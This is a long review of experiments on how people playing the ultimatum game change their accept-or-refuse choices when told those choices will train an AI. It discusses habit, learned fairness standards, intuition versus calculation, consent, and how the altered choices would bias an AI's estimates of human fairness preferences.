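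The claim that people refuse offers to "instill fairness" therefore assumes that they had something like the first or second kind of AI in mind. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers measured refusals, not beliefs about the AI. They expect people to adapt if they know how the AI learns, for example by punishing low offers more when it maximises its own reward than when it tries to match people's sense of fairness. The participants may also have given the AI's methods little thought, a possibility that Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) took up in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*

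People who can train an AI do not always try to make it fairer. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations there. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours. Responders in the ultimatum game have fewer ways to mistrain an AI, because they can only accept or refuse an offer.

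### Human and AI proposers

In both experiments, participants responded similarly to offers from humans and from AI. The difference was nearly significant in the first experiment (p = 0.051) but not in the second (p = 0.52), and neither experiment showed a significant difference for unfair offers in particular. Most earlier studies had found that people accept more unfair offers from a computer than from a person, although Torta and colleagues found the opposite in 2013. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their anonymous silhouettes provoked less emotion than the partners in earlier studies, one of whom was an actor sitting across from the participant. They also suspect that people may be less engaged online than in a laboratory.

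Newer studies conflict on the direction of the difference. *Lay Belief about AI and Its Decision-Making* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, 2026) found that people behave more like the selfish player of economic theory when they think they are facing an AI. Participants were offered 10 cents out of a dollar (Whitehead, *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*). According to the technology news site TechRound, 49.2% accepted the offer from a supposed AI and 37.5% from a human. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI acts on reason and people act on feeling. In one of their surveys, participants gave AI 8.35 and a typical human 4.33 on a scale from feeling to reason that went up to 9 (PublicPolicy.ie, *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*).

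Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found a very small difference in the other direction. Their participants set the lowest offer they would accept, once for a human proposer and once for ChatGPT deciding on a human's behalf. The average was 4.12 for the human and 4.17 for ChatGPT (p = 0.027), a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Dvorak and colleagues could detect it because 1,936 people answered both questions. Treiman and colleagues had far fewer participants and could easily have missed a difference that small.

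Treiman and colleagues would probably have noticed a difference as large as the one Vijayakumar and colleagues found, at least if it applied to all offers. Statisticians often compare acceptance rates using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing. The gap between 49.2% and 37.5% is 0.48 on that scale, while Treiman and colleagues estimated differences of 0.11 and 0.06 between human and AI proposers. The size of the offers may explain some of the discrepancy, since 10% was the lowest share Treiman and colleagues used, and people may care more about who makes an offer that low. The repeated rounds may matter too. Someone who answers 24 offers in six minutes might settle on a rule such as "accept $4 or more" and stop looking at the icon.

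Studies also differ in who gets the AI's share of the money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* compared five versions of a machine partner. Its earnings went to its programmer, to an uninvolved participant, to the machine itself or to nobody, and in the fifth version participants heard nothing about where the earnings went. Refusing a low offer costs another person money if the earnings go to the programmer or the uninvolved participant, but not if they go to nobody. Treiman and colleagues do not report what they told participants about the AI's share, so participants may have differed in whom they thought they were punishing.

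In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), two players took turns making offers on how to split 100 points over up to three stages, with the points losing value at each stage. As in the 2023 experiments, responders were about as willing to accept unfair offers from an AI as from a human. They became significantly more willing to accept the AI's unfair offers when its earnings could benefit another participant. Fu and colleagues also describe a repeated ultimatum game in which Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people reject disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. Repetition therefore doesn't always make people ignore who is making the offer.

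*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people consider it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human. This norm could make refusing an AI's offer feel easier, but it cannot explain the training effect by itself, because trainers and controls in the 2023 experiments faced AI proposers equally often.

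## The 2024 experiments: the change outlasted the training

The 2023 paper covers only the first session of each experiment. Treiman and colleagues had told participants about a follow-up session mainly so that they would care about the AI they were training, and left out its results because they weren't relevant to the paper's questions. In 2024, they published results from people who came back to play the game again, this time after being told that their responses would not train an AI. People who had trained an AI in the first session kept up their changed behaviour, and the researchers concluded that "the new behavioral routine had become habitual".

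### Five experiments, not seven

The 2024 paper reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200–300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university. Treiman and colleagues found that people changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly.

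TRIADS describes a version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI, so trainers could not hope for a favour in return. This version does not appear in the 2023 paper and probably belongs to the longer series.

Two of the five experiments are probably the ones from 2023. The researchers, the game, the two kinds of proposer and the range of offers are the same. The 2023 experiments also had follow-up sessions whose results were still unpublished, and their samples of 213 and 336 people roughly fit the university's description. This doesn't prove the overlap, but the evidence is strong enough that we should count five experiments in total, since counting seven may include about 550 people twice.

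All five experiments also came from one research group and used the same game. They are good evidence that the effect appears repeatedly in this game, but they can't show whether it would appear in others.

### Why the second session matters

After the training ended, the returning trainers did not simply accept whatever they were offered. Someone who had refused $2 only to get better offers later would have had no reason to keep refusing, because her refusals no longer trained the AI.

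Refusing may also have cost them more the second time. At the 15% bonus that the researchers promised for the follow-up session in 2023, and with the same range of offers, a participant who refuses every unfair offer gives up

½ × $2 × 0.15 = $0.15

in expectation, three times as much as before. This is still far less than the "few bucks" that WashU mentions.

The second session is therefore evidence against the idea that trainers refused offers only to get better ones later. Some may still have begun with that motive in the first session and continued for another reason, such as habit, in the second.

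Some descriptions of the result overstate it. *Role Reversals*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, reports that participants kept the behaviour "even in the absence of AI". The training had ended, but participants were repeating a task in which AI made some of the offers. In the same article, Ho says that "the changes persisted over time", which is true of the interval between the sessions. However, a single later session cannot show whether the change was stable or already fading.

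It is also unclear when the researchers formed the habit hypothesis. In 2023 they described the follow-up session as a way to give participants a stake in the training, so the evidence for persistence may come partly from sessions that they did not design mainly to test for habit. This is a reason to treat habit as one possible explanation for the difference between the groups, though the difference itself is still real.

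### What makes a behaviour a habit

Psychologists usually define a habit as an automatic response to a particular situation, which is narrower than the everyday sense of anything a person keeps doing. *Gamification of Behavior Change* gives the example of going to the gym after work and describes two ways such habits form. If the consequences are good, the person becomes more likely to do the same thing in the same situation. Repetition can also strengthen the response by itself.

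Repetition in a familiar situation isn't enough to identify a habit, though. The behaviour also has to continue after its result has become useless to the person. If a woman stops at the same café every morning because she likes the coffee, and goes elsewhere when the coffee gets bad, her visits weren't a habit. But if a man moves house and, a week later, drives from work to his old address, he is acting out of habit. He doesn't want to go there, but the end of the working day and the familiar road set off the old response.

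Psychologists recreate the man's situation in the laboratory with an outcome-revaluation test. Participants first learn which responses earn something valuable. The researchers then change what the outcomes are worth and check whether participants keep responding the same way. Those who adjust were responding to get the outcome, while those who know about the change and still respond as before are showing a habit.

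In the first session, a trainer who refused $2 lost the money, left the proposer with nothing and taught an AI something. Treiman and colleagues then told participants that the training was over, so in the second session her refusal no longer taught the AI anything. If she still refused more often than someone who had never trained an AI, her behaviour seems not to have responded to that change, which is the best argument that refusing had become a habit.

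The argument is incomplete because refusing a low offer did more than train the AI. People who have never heard of AI training also refuse low offers, to punish the proposer or because they don't want to accept an insulting share. If the first session made a trainer care more about these things, she still has a reason to keep refusing after the training ends.

### Whether one session could form a habit

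In a six-minute session in 2023, a participant saw only about 12 unfair offers. Many participants would have refused some of these anyway, so the training led most people to refuse only a few more.

Researchers who want to create habits use far more practice. In the second experiment of *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, participants came to the laboratory, trained at home for 30 minutes a day for the next six days, and returned for a final session. They saw some stimuli 74 times (the short training) and others 518 times. Even 74 is about six times the number of unfair offers in a 2023 session, even if we treat offers of $1, $2 and $3 as the same situation.

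Habits may form faster under the right conditions. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a method that produces inflexible, habit-like responses within about an hour. The method is new, and its developers had to exclude around half of the participants from one version and about 30% from the next. They say they have not yet checked it against other habit tasks or people's habits in daily life. Their work makes it more plausible that a habit can form in a single session, but their session was roughly ten times as long as the one in the 2023 experiments, and they designed the task to produce habits.

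The ultimatum game also gave participants little of the reward that strengthens a habit. Refusing an offer earned no money, and participants didn't learn which round counted until the end. The satisfaction of rejecting a low offer might act as an immediate reward, but the control group could feel it too.

Participants also had time to override an automatic response. The man who drives to his old address is probably thinking about something else, whereas a responder who has just read "I get $8 and you get $2" and has unlimited time to answer can much more easily notice that her reason for refusing no longer applies.

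A simpler possibility is that participants were following a rule they remembered. A trainer might decide in the first few rounds to refuse anything below $4, then apply the same rule when she returns to avoid thinking it through again. Kool told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out". Following a rule for convenience may look like habit, but she can drop the rule as soon as she has a good reason to. The researchers did not ask participants about their motivations or strategies, so they can't tell how many were following a rule.

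The habit explanation also requires that a deliberate routine became automatic. In 2025, Treiman and colleagues wrote that it was still unknown whether people change their choices intuitively or after deliberation. If trainers were already refusing instinctively in the first session, they had no deliberate routine to turn into a habit by the second.

### Consistency, expectations and disbelief

People may have kept refusing because they wanted to be consistent. A participant who remembers turning down $3 in the first session may feel awkward about accepting $3 from the same kind of proposer in another study by the same researchers. She may also think the researchers want to see the same behaviour again, so the wish to please them could outlast the training. Researchers could test the consistency explanation by asking returning participants what they did in the first session. If it is right,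 people who remember their earlier answers should stick to them more closely than people who don't.

Some trainers also returned with different expectations. In the 2023 experiments, participants who trained an AI for themselves expected to face it in the follow-up session. If they believed they had taught it to be fair, a low offer from it may have annoyed them more than it would annoy controls, who never tried to teach it anything. This could produce a lasting difference even if no habit had formed. It would not explain stricter responses to human proposers, or a lasting change among people who had trained an AI for others.

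Others may not have believed that the training was over. They had already taken part in a study that used their choices to train an AI, and the second session recorded the same kind of choices. A sceptical participant could reasonably suspect that the researchers would train the AI on these too, and so keep trying to teach it.

We can work out how common this disbelief would need to be. Suppose the difference between trainers and controls in the first session was G, and that in the second session only a fraction q of the trainers still thought they were training an AI. If those people behaved exactly as before and everyone else went back to normal, the difference in the second session would be

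q × G

In the first 2023 experiment, trainers were stricter about unfair offers by about 0.36 standard deviations. If a quarter of them didn't believe the announcement and only they stayed stricter, the average difference would be just 0.09, probably too small for a study of that size to detect. Disbelief could explain a small lasting effect much more easily than one as large as the original, which would require most trainers to disbelieve the announcement.

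Researchers can ask participants directly what they believed. In two of the studies in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether they had believed the other players were real, and those who said no gave a reason. Participants also reported whether they had noticed their own choices changing. In the ultimatum game, researchers could ask former trainers at the end of the second session whether they thought an AI was still learning from them, and repeat the analysis without those who said yes.

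### Who came back

Treiman and colleagues assigned participants to groups at random, so apart from the training, the groups in the first session should have differed only by chance. But participants decided whether to return for the second session. If strict people were more likely to return in one group than in the other, the groups could have differed in the second session even if the training had no lasting effect.

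Here is an invented example. Each group has 100 people. Half of them are strict and normally refuse 80% of unfair offers, and the other half are lenient and refuse 20%. In the second session everyone goes back to their normal behaviour, so the training has no lasting effect. In the control group, strict and lenient people return equally often, and the average refusal rate is 50%. In the training group, 40 of the 50 strict people return but only 20 of the 50 lenient ones, and the average is

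(40 × 80% + 20 × 20%) ÷ 60 = 60%

The former trainers now look 10 percentage points stricter, purely because of who came back.

In the 2023 experiments, participants had a plausible reason to return in this pattern. Someone who had refused many low offers in order to teach an AI she would meet later could expect a generous opponent and a bigger bonus. Someone who had accepted every offer had less reason to expect this, and controls would not be returning to an AI they had trained. The pattern could also be reversed if the people who cared most about money were the most eager for the larger bonus.

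Researchers could first compare the two groups' return rates, then compare the first-session choices of participants who returned with those of participants who did not. Similar return rates would be some reassurance but not proof, because different kinds of people could have returned in each group. A better design would end the training midway through a single session, with researchers announcing after 24 rounds that the AI had finished learning and participants then playing another 24. Few people would drop out at that point, so selective return would hardly affect the results. This design would show whether the change continues once choices no longer train the AI, though not whether it lasts for days.

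### Learning a stricter standard

The first session may also have changed what participants considered fair. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) showed in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others’ preferences* that a short experience can do this, though they studied people learning from another person, not from an AI.

In the first experiment, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk began by responding for themselves to offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They also rated how fair many of the offers were. Next, they responded on behalf of another person, called the Teacher, and after each choice they saw what the Teacher would have preferred. Finally, they responded for themselves again.

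Both groups had a Teacher who rejected offers that gave the Teacher too little. For one group, the Teacher also rejected offers that gave the Teacher too much, which people rarely do because it means giving up the larger share. The experiment tested whether participants would copy this preference when their own money was at stake.

Zhang and colleagues found that having the stricter Teacher had a modest effect on how much people's rejection rates changed between the first and last phases. For offers of about 70 cents, people with the stricter Teacher shifted 10 percentage points further towards rejection than the others did. For offers of about 90 cents, the difference was 15 points. The stricter Teacher's group also lowered their fairness ratings for these offers by about one point more on a seven-point scale, so their judgement of the offers had changed along with their choices.

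In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people had learned a separate response to each offer or a general standard by giving no feedback on the most extreme offers. Participants could see that the Teacher disliked getting 70 cents, but not what the Teacher thought of 90. Compared with the other group, those with the stricter Teacher still became 12 percentage points more likely to reject about 90 cents on their own behalf.

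Zhang and colleagues compared several computer models of how participants learned to answer for the Teacher. In some, participants learned the value of accepting or rejecting each kind of offer separately. In the model that fitted best, they used the feedback to estimate the Teacher's α and β, which in the Fehr–Schmidt formula measure dislike of being behind and of being ahead. A participant who concludes that the Teacher has a high β can work out that the Teacher would also reject 90 cents. She could not work that out if she had only learned which response went with one particular offer.

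So people can carry a pattern of refusals from one setting into their own later choices because they have learned a standard. Former trainers might have done something similar. A participant who wants to teach an AI what is fair has to decide what it should learn, and after refusing $3 several times to teach it, she may come to see $3 as unacceptable herself. In the formula, her α would have gone up.

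The comparison has limits. Zhang and colleagues' participants learned from someone else's feedback, whereas people who train an AI are the teachers and receive no feedback. The participants also made their later choices in the same experiment, with no second session on another day. The two groups differed only on offers that favoured the participant, while the AI-training effect mainly concerns offers that favour the proposer. Both Teachers rejected offers that favoured the proposer, and both groups became more likely to reject them, but there was no comparison group with an indifferent Teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite their own earlier study, which included an indifferent Teacher and found that people can also learn to reject these offers.

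Repetition could also have played a part. In the second experiment, participants still answered the extreme offers for the Teacher, and those with the stricter Teacher increasingly rejected offers of 90 cents as the phase went on, so they had practised the response before they answered for themselves. The lack of feedback shows that they worked out the response from a general standard, but practice could still have affected their later choices. The changed fairness ratings are harder to explain by practice alone, because a person can refuse an offer automatically without thinking it any less fair.

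### How to tell a habit from a stricter standard

The most useful next experiment would apply an outcome-revaluation test to the ultimatum game. Former trainers and controls would play ordinary rounds mixed with rounds of the impunity game, which psychologists have used to study anger. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps the money.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula makes a clear prediction about these rounds. Suppose the offer is s dollars out of 10, with s below 5. Accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s), as before. Refusing now gives the responder nothing and the proposer 10 − s, so it is worth −α(10 − s). The difference between accepting and refusing is

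s − α(10 − 2s) + α(10 − s) = s(1 + α)

This is positive for any α of zero or more, so a responder should accept every offer, however much she dislikes getting less than the proposer. With an α of 1, for example, accepting $2 is worth −4 to her and refusing it is worth −8. A higher α therefore cannot explain why a former trainer refuses more offers in these rounds. Habit could explain it, especially if a short deadline leaves her little time to correct herself.

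The second part of the experiment would move participants from the familiar game to a new task. They might see splits between two strangers, on a page with a different design, and say which ones they would allow. A habit depends on the situation that triggers it, so it should have little effect here, but a stricter standard should still affect their answers. The table shows the difference each explanation predicts between former trainers and controls.

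| Explanation | Ordinary rounds | Rounds in which the proposer keeps the money | Splits between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Trainers refuse more | Trainers refuse more, most of all under a deadline | Little difference |
| Wish to be consistent | Trainers refuse more | Little difference, since the new rule is a reason to change | Little difference |
| Stricter standard | Trainers refuse more | Little difference | Trainers allow fewer unequal splits |

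The third column is harder to interpret because people usually refuse some offers out of anger, even when the proposer loses nothing. A former trainer with a stricter standard might refuse $3 because the offer made them angrier. A stricter standard, unlike a habit, would also affect their decisions about the strangers' splits. If former trainers were stricter in both cases, they might have acquired a habit as well as a new standard, and the researchers would need to compare quick and slow responses to separate the two.

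The researchers could also vary the amount of practice by giving different people, for example, 6, 24 or 96 rounds of training. If the change is a habit, it should last better after 96 rounds than after 6, because habits grow stronger with repetition. Someone might need only a few rounds to decide that $3 is unfair.

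## Experiments since 2025: intuition or calculation

Habit or a stricter standard might explain why trainers kept refusing low offers after training ended, but not why they started. When the 2024 results came out, WashU reported that Treiman was already running follow-up experiments on the motives and strategies of people who train AI. In June 2025, she, Ho and Kool published three experiments on whether people change their choices either intuitively because of social norms or deliberately to make money.

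Until then, the researchers had described the motive in different ways. After the 2023 experiments, Kool told TRIADS that people who expected to meet the AI later "think about the consequences of their actions". He was more cautious in a 2024 WashU article, where he said the experiment might simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman said in the same article that people "will intentionally change their behavior" when they know it will train an AI. In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues wrote that people do this "to instill desired routines into AI", which implies a purpose.

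The earlier experiments could not settle whether trainers acted on intuition or calculation. A trainer might have refused $2 to get better offers later, or just because they hated being offered so little.

### An AI that answers offers

In 2025, Treiman and colleagues told trainers that the AI would learn to respond to offers, rather than make them as it had in 2023. Participants still played the responder in the first session, but in the follow-up session people would make the proposals and the AI would accept or refuse. Some participants trained an AI that would answer their own proposals, and others one that would answer other people's. A control group heard nothing about training.

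This reverses the selfish incentive. Suppose a trainer is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she gets $2 and the AI learns to accept $2, so in the follow-up session she can offer it $2 and keep $8. If she refuses, she gets nothing and the AI learns to hold out for, say, $4. She then has to offer it $4 and keeps only $6, so refusing costs her $2 in each session.

The table extends the example to a trainer who accepts any offer above a minimum. It assumes that offers of $1 to $6 come up equally often, that the AI learns her minimum exactly, and that a later round counts as much as a current one. Whether the AI or the trainer makes the offer, it is the least the other would accept.

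| Lowest offer she accepts | Average earned per round now | Now plus later, if the AI makes offers | Now plus later, if the AI answers offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.50 | $4.50 | $12.50 |
| $2 | $3.33 | $5.33 | $11.33 |
| $3 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $10.00 |
| $4 | $2.50 | $6.50 | $8.50 |
| $5 | $1.83 | $6.83 | $6.83 |

A selfish trainer earns more as she gets stricter if the AI makes offers, but each increase in strictness lowers her earnings if the AI responds to offers.

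In 2025, a selfish trainer's best choice was to accept, however much influence she thought she had over the AI, because accepting paid more immediately and a more lenient AI could only help her later. In 2023, her best choice depended partly on how much influence she thought she had.

For many people, though, the later incentive may have been weaker than the example implies. A trainer who plans to offer $4 anyway, as the average proposer does, loses nothing in the follow-up session if the AI rejects anything less. She earns $2 + $6 = $8 if she accepts the $2 offer and $6 if she refuses it. Refusing therefore costs her only the $2 that any responder would give up, so the training gives her no extra reason to accept.

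### Comparing trainers with controls

Treiman and colleagues found that participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have raised their present and future earnings. They took this as a sign that people rely more on intuition when training AI, and concluded that people often embed their biases in it.

The refusals are good evidence that those trainers were not simply maximising their money. But people also refuse many low offers when no AI is involved. In *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015), 306 psychology students at a Californian university each responded to 20 offers. They accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers, 27% of $2 offers and 20% of $1 offers. They refused about 69% of the offers from $1 to $3, which the AI-training experiments count as unfair.

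Trainers would probably refuse many unfair offers even if the training had no effect on them. The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that participants rejected such offers, but it doesn't give the separate rates for trainers and controls needed to interpret the result. If trainers refused less often than controls, some of them were responding to the incentive. If the rates were equal, trainers may have ignored the incentive, or a wish to earn more may have cancelled out a wish to teach fairness. If trainers refused more often, something about the training led them to act against their own financial interest.

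### Deliberate refusals

Treiman and colleagues pair intuition with social norms and deliberation with personal gain. The pairing draws on a common idea in psychology that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic and the other slow and effortful, often called System 1 and System 2. But how someone thinks is separate from what she wants. She might take $2 without thinking because it is free money, or refuse it after thinking hard about how an AI ought to behave.

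Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2016) describe the dislike of unfair treatment as a preference and note that many people will spend resources to punish unfairness. Someone with that preference can work out exactly what refusing an unfair deal will cost her and still think it worthwhile. She may want the AI to refuse such deals too. Her choices alone don't distinguish her from someone who refuses in a flash of annoyance.

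A wish to help other participants explains the refusals less well, and so does the hope of a returned favour, which Treiman and colleagues suggested in 2023. In the 2025 design, the later participants are proposers, and a strict AI leaves them with less money. A trainer who wanted to do them a favour, or hoped to receive one, should have accepted low offers.

The table shows how each motive should change a trainer's choices relative to a control participant's under the two designs. The first row is for people who train an AI for themselves, and the second is for people who train one for others.

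| Motive | AI learns to make offers | AI learns to answer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Earning more herself | Refuses more | Accepts more |
| Helping other participants, or returning an expected favour | Refuses more | Accepts more |
| Teaching the AI a standard of fairness | Refuses more | Refuses more |
| Stronger gut reaction to unfair offers | Refuses more | Refuses more |

Changing the AI's role therefore separates the two motives that involve later earnings from the two that don't. But it can't separate a deliberate attempt to teach the AI fairness from a gut reaction, and the 2025 conclusion depends on that distinction.

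These predictions assume that participants understood the AI's role, and some may not have. They had been responders themselves, and the AI was learning that role, so they could easily have pictured it taking their place. Someone who lets an AI bargain for her has good reason to want a strict one, because a selfish proposer who knows that it holds out for $4 will offer $4, even if he would have offered a less strict AI only $1. A participant who thought the AI would represent her could therefore have calculated carefully and decided to refuse low offers, without realising that she would be its opponent.

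Others may never have worked out the later incentive. To do so, a participant has to realise that the AI will copy her, that she will be the one making proposals, and that a lenient AI will let her keep more. If she misses any of these steps, she sees no new reason to accept low offers, and her choice looks the same to her as a control participant's. That could explain why trainers refused as often as controls, but not why they would refuse more often.

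Researchers could test participants' understanding before the first offer. They might describe one AI that accepts $2 and another that refuses anything under $4, and pay participants for correctly choosing which one they could earn more from in the follow-up session. Anyone who chooses correctly and then refuses low offers knows that she is giving up money. That would rule out confusion as the reason for her refusals, though they could still be impulsive.

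### Whether people who reflect accept more

The best support for the intuitive reading comes from research on ordinary ultimatum games. Calvillo and Burgeno tested whether an unfair offer automatically makes people want to punish the proposer, so that taking the money requires effort, or whether the money automatically tempts them, so that refusing it requires effort.

Calvillo and Burgeno measured how readily people reflect with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that seems obvious is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

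In the first study, 184 students each responded to one offer of $2 out of $10, and 54.3% accepted. The students who accepted solved an average of 1.16 of the seven puzzles, and those who refused solved 0.76. The correlation between the test score and accepting was 0.15 (p = 0.038). The students also rated how much they rely on logic and on hunches, but these ratings did not significantly predict their choices.

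The second study used the 20 offers and a longer test of 17 puzzles. The correlation between the score and the overall acceptance rate was 0.14 (p = 0.013). Students with high scores tended to accept offers of every size more often, though Calvillo and Burgeno had expected reflection to matter only for unfair offers. They found no significant evidence that the relationship depended on how fair the offer was. If reflection works by holding back anger at unfair offers, it should make less difference when the offer is nearly equal.

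A correlation of 0.14 is also weak. Squaring it shows that differences in test scores account for about 2% of the variation in acceptance rates. We can use it to check whether less reflection could plausibly produce the AI-training effect. In the first 2023 experiment, trainers' acceptance of unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations lower than controls'. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the training would have to lower reflection by

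0.36 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 2.6 standard deviations

which is implausibly large. This is only a rough check, because the test measures a lasting difference between people, and how hard someone thinks on a particular occasion may matter more. The puzzles also involve arithmetic, so the scores may partly reflect skill with numbers.

Experiments that temporarily change how people think are more relevant, and Calvillo and Burgeno review several. Cappelletti, Güth and Ploner found in 2011 that responders rejected more unfair offers under time pressure. Grimm and Mengel, also in 2011, found that responders accepted more of them after a ten-minute wait. Other researchers found that people rejected more offers when they were short of sleep, drunk or mentally tired. Sleep loss and alcohol can affect mood as well as reasoning, so time pressure and waiting are better tests of the effect of reasoning.

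Some of the evidence they review supports the opposite view. In 2006, Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers believe helps people control selfish impulses. Participants accepted more unfair offers, which suggests that refusing them takes self-control. Mussel and colleagues found in 2013 that people who rejected unfair offers took longer to decide and reported enjoying effortful thinking more. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant difference in intelligence, attention or memory between people who accepted unfair offers and those who rejected them.

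Response times would not show whether AI trainers are relying on intuition or calculation either. A trainer might take four seconds over a $3 offer because she is thinking about what the AI will learn, or because she is torn between her annoyance and the money.

### Why training would make people more intuitive

If refusing is usually intuitive, that explains why people refuse low offers in general, but not why the groups differ, since control participants have the same intuitions. Being told that their choices will train an AI must either strengthen people's gut reaction or make them rely on it more. It isn't obvious why they would rely on it more, since learning that a choice has further consequences is normally a reason to think harder about it.

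The intuitive explanation is easier to imagine. A reminder about training might make participants think about fairness, so that a $2 offer seems more insulting. They would then refuse more often without planning to influence the AI. This would fit Kool's suggestion in 2024 that the experiment brought out tendencies people already had.

An experiment could test both possibilities by varying both training and thinking time. Half of the trainers and half of the controls would have to answer within a few seconds, while the rest would have to wait before answering. Suppose that under the deadline, trainers refuse 70% of unfair offers and controls refuse 60%. If the rates after the wait are 60% and 50%, people refuse more when rushed, but training raises refusals by 10 percentage points either way, so its effect does not depend on haste. If the rates are 52% and 50%, thinking has removed most of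 the training effect, which would be good evidence that the effect is intuitive. If the effect grows with time to think, trainers are probably refusing on purpose.

### People who read how the AI would learn

*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two newer experiments that offer some evidence on this question. They examined what happens when people can consent to AI training, as privacy rules increasingly require. Kool's research group, the CDM Lab, lists the paper as submitted rather than published.

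The researchers tested three ways in which asking for consent could change the choices an AI learns from. People who consent might differ from people who don't. People might behave differently if they know that training is taking place. Or they might behave differently only if they read about how their data will be used.

In the first experiment, participants again played the responder in the ultimatum game. The researchers varied whether participants could opt into training an AI for future participants and whether they could read about how their choices would train it. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who did not know about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

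The people who opted in without reading the information knew that an AI would learn from them, yet they showed no clear change. This counts against the idea that any mention of AI training is enough to provoke a stronger gut reaction. Selfish calculation also fits poorly, because the information concerned an AI for future participants, so readers had no obvious way to profit from it. A deliberate wish to teach the AI fits the result better than the 2025 conclusion does. But reading about the people who will face the AI could also affect participants' feelings, for instance by making them picture someone else receiving an insulting offer.

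The comparison has a weakness because the readers chose to read. They may be more conscientious, or care more about fairness, than those who didn't. Suppose 20 of every 100 participants are readers who refuse 70% of unfair offers whether or not they know about the training, and the other 80 refuse 50%. A group told nothing about training would contain both kinds and refuse 54%. The non-readers would then look much like the uninformed group, at 50% against 54%, and the readers would look stricter, even if the training had no effect.

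A fairer comparison would set everyone who had the chance to read against everyone who did not, whether or not they read, because the researchers decide who gets the chance. The difficulty is that the people who skip the information dilute the effect. If reading lowers acceptance by 0.36 standard deviations and 30% of people read, the average for the whole group falls by only about 0.11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups of equal size, researchers need about

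15.7 ÷ d²

people in each group. That is about 120 people for a difference of 0.36, but about 1,300 for the diluted one. Researchers could avoid the problem by randomly assigning some participants to read the information and checking that they understood it.

The second experiment compared brief and detailed information. People spent about as long reading either version, and their behaviour changed by similar amounts. If trainers were carefully working out how to influence the AI, we might expect more detail to change their choices more. But given the similar reading times, people probably skimmed the longer version and may have missed the extra detail. One simple fact, such as that other people will face this AI, may have been enough to change their choices.

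Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes their choices only if they engage with the information. This may help explain why the effect appeared so reliably in the 2023 experiments, where the instructions told every trainer which people would face the AI, and a caption reminded them of the training while they played. People who click past a consent notice get much less information.

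The 2025 and 2026 experiments extend the earlier work to a new role for the AI and to voluntary consent, but the same three researchers ran them using the same game. An independent team replicating the effect could learn more by also changing the game, for example by using a dictator game with a control group that hears nothing about training, or by raising the stakes from a few cents to several dollars.

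## What the altered choices do to an AI trained on them

If knowing about the training makes people stricter, an AI trained on their answers will overestimate how much they normally demand. Who gains and who loses depends on what the AI is used for.

### How one dollar changes the estimate

The numbers here are an illustration, not data. Suppose a responder who has heard nothing about AI training is only just willing to accept $2 out of $10. Once she knows that her choices will train an AI, her lowest acceptable offer rises to $3. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a lowest acceptable offer of t dollars means that

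α = t ÷ (10 − 2t)

For $2 this gives α = 2/6, or about 0.33. For $3 it gives 3/4, or 0.75. A one-dollar change more than doubles the estimate of how much she dislikes getting less than the other player.

The next dollar would raise α even more, since a lowest acceptable offer of $4 gives an α of 2. A few strict people can therefore distort the average. If nine people in a group of ten would accept $2 and the tenth would accept no less than $4, their average α is 0.5. A developer who puts that figure back into the formula will conclude that the typical member of the group would accept no less than $2.50.

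The error in dollars also grows with the sum being split. According to the formula, someone with an α of 0.33 accepts as little as 20% of any amount, while someone with an α of 0.75 needs at least 30%. The difference is $1 on a $10 split and $10 on a $100 split. An AI that applies the formula to larger sums may overestimate refusals even more, because people in the experiment in Northeast India became more willing to accept low shares as the stakes rose.

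### An AI that makes the offers

The first case is an AI proposer that learns each person's α and tries to keep as much as it can. If it has learned 0.33, it offers her $2 and keeps $8. If it has learned 0.75, it offers $3 and keeps $7. If she would still accept $2 once she is no longer training it, the higher offer means the AI's owner loses $1 a round to her, though no deal fails. She has taught the AI to treat her better than it needed to, which may be what she wanted.

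The opposite mistake costs far more. If she really does insist on $3 and the AI has learned 0.33, it offers $2 and she refuses. She loses the $3 she would have accepted, and the owner loses $7. An AI that isn't sure which figure is right can offer $3 and keep $7 for certain, or offer $2 and keep $8 with some probability p. The lower offer pays only if

8p > 7

so the AI has to be more than 87.5% sure that she will take $2. An owner who thinks that she probably exaggerated should often act as though she meant it.

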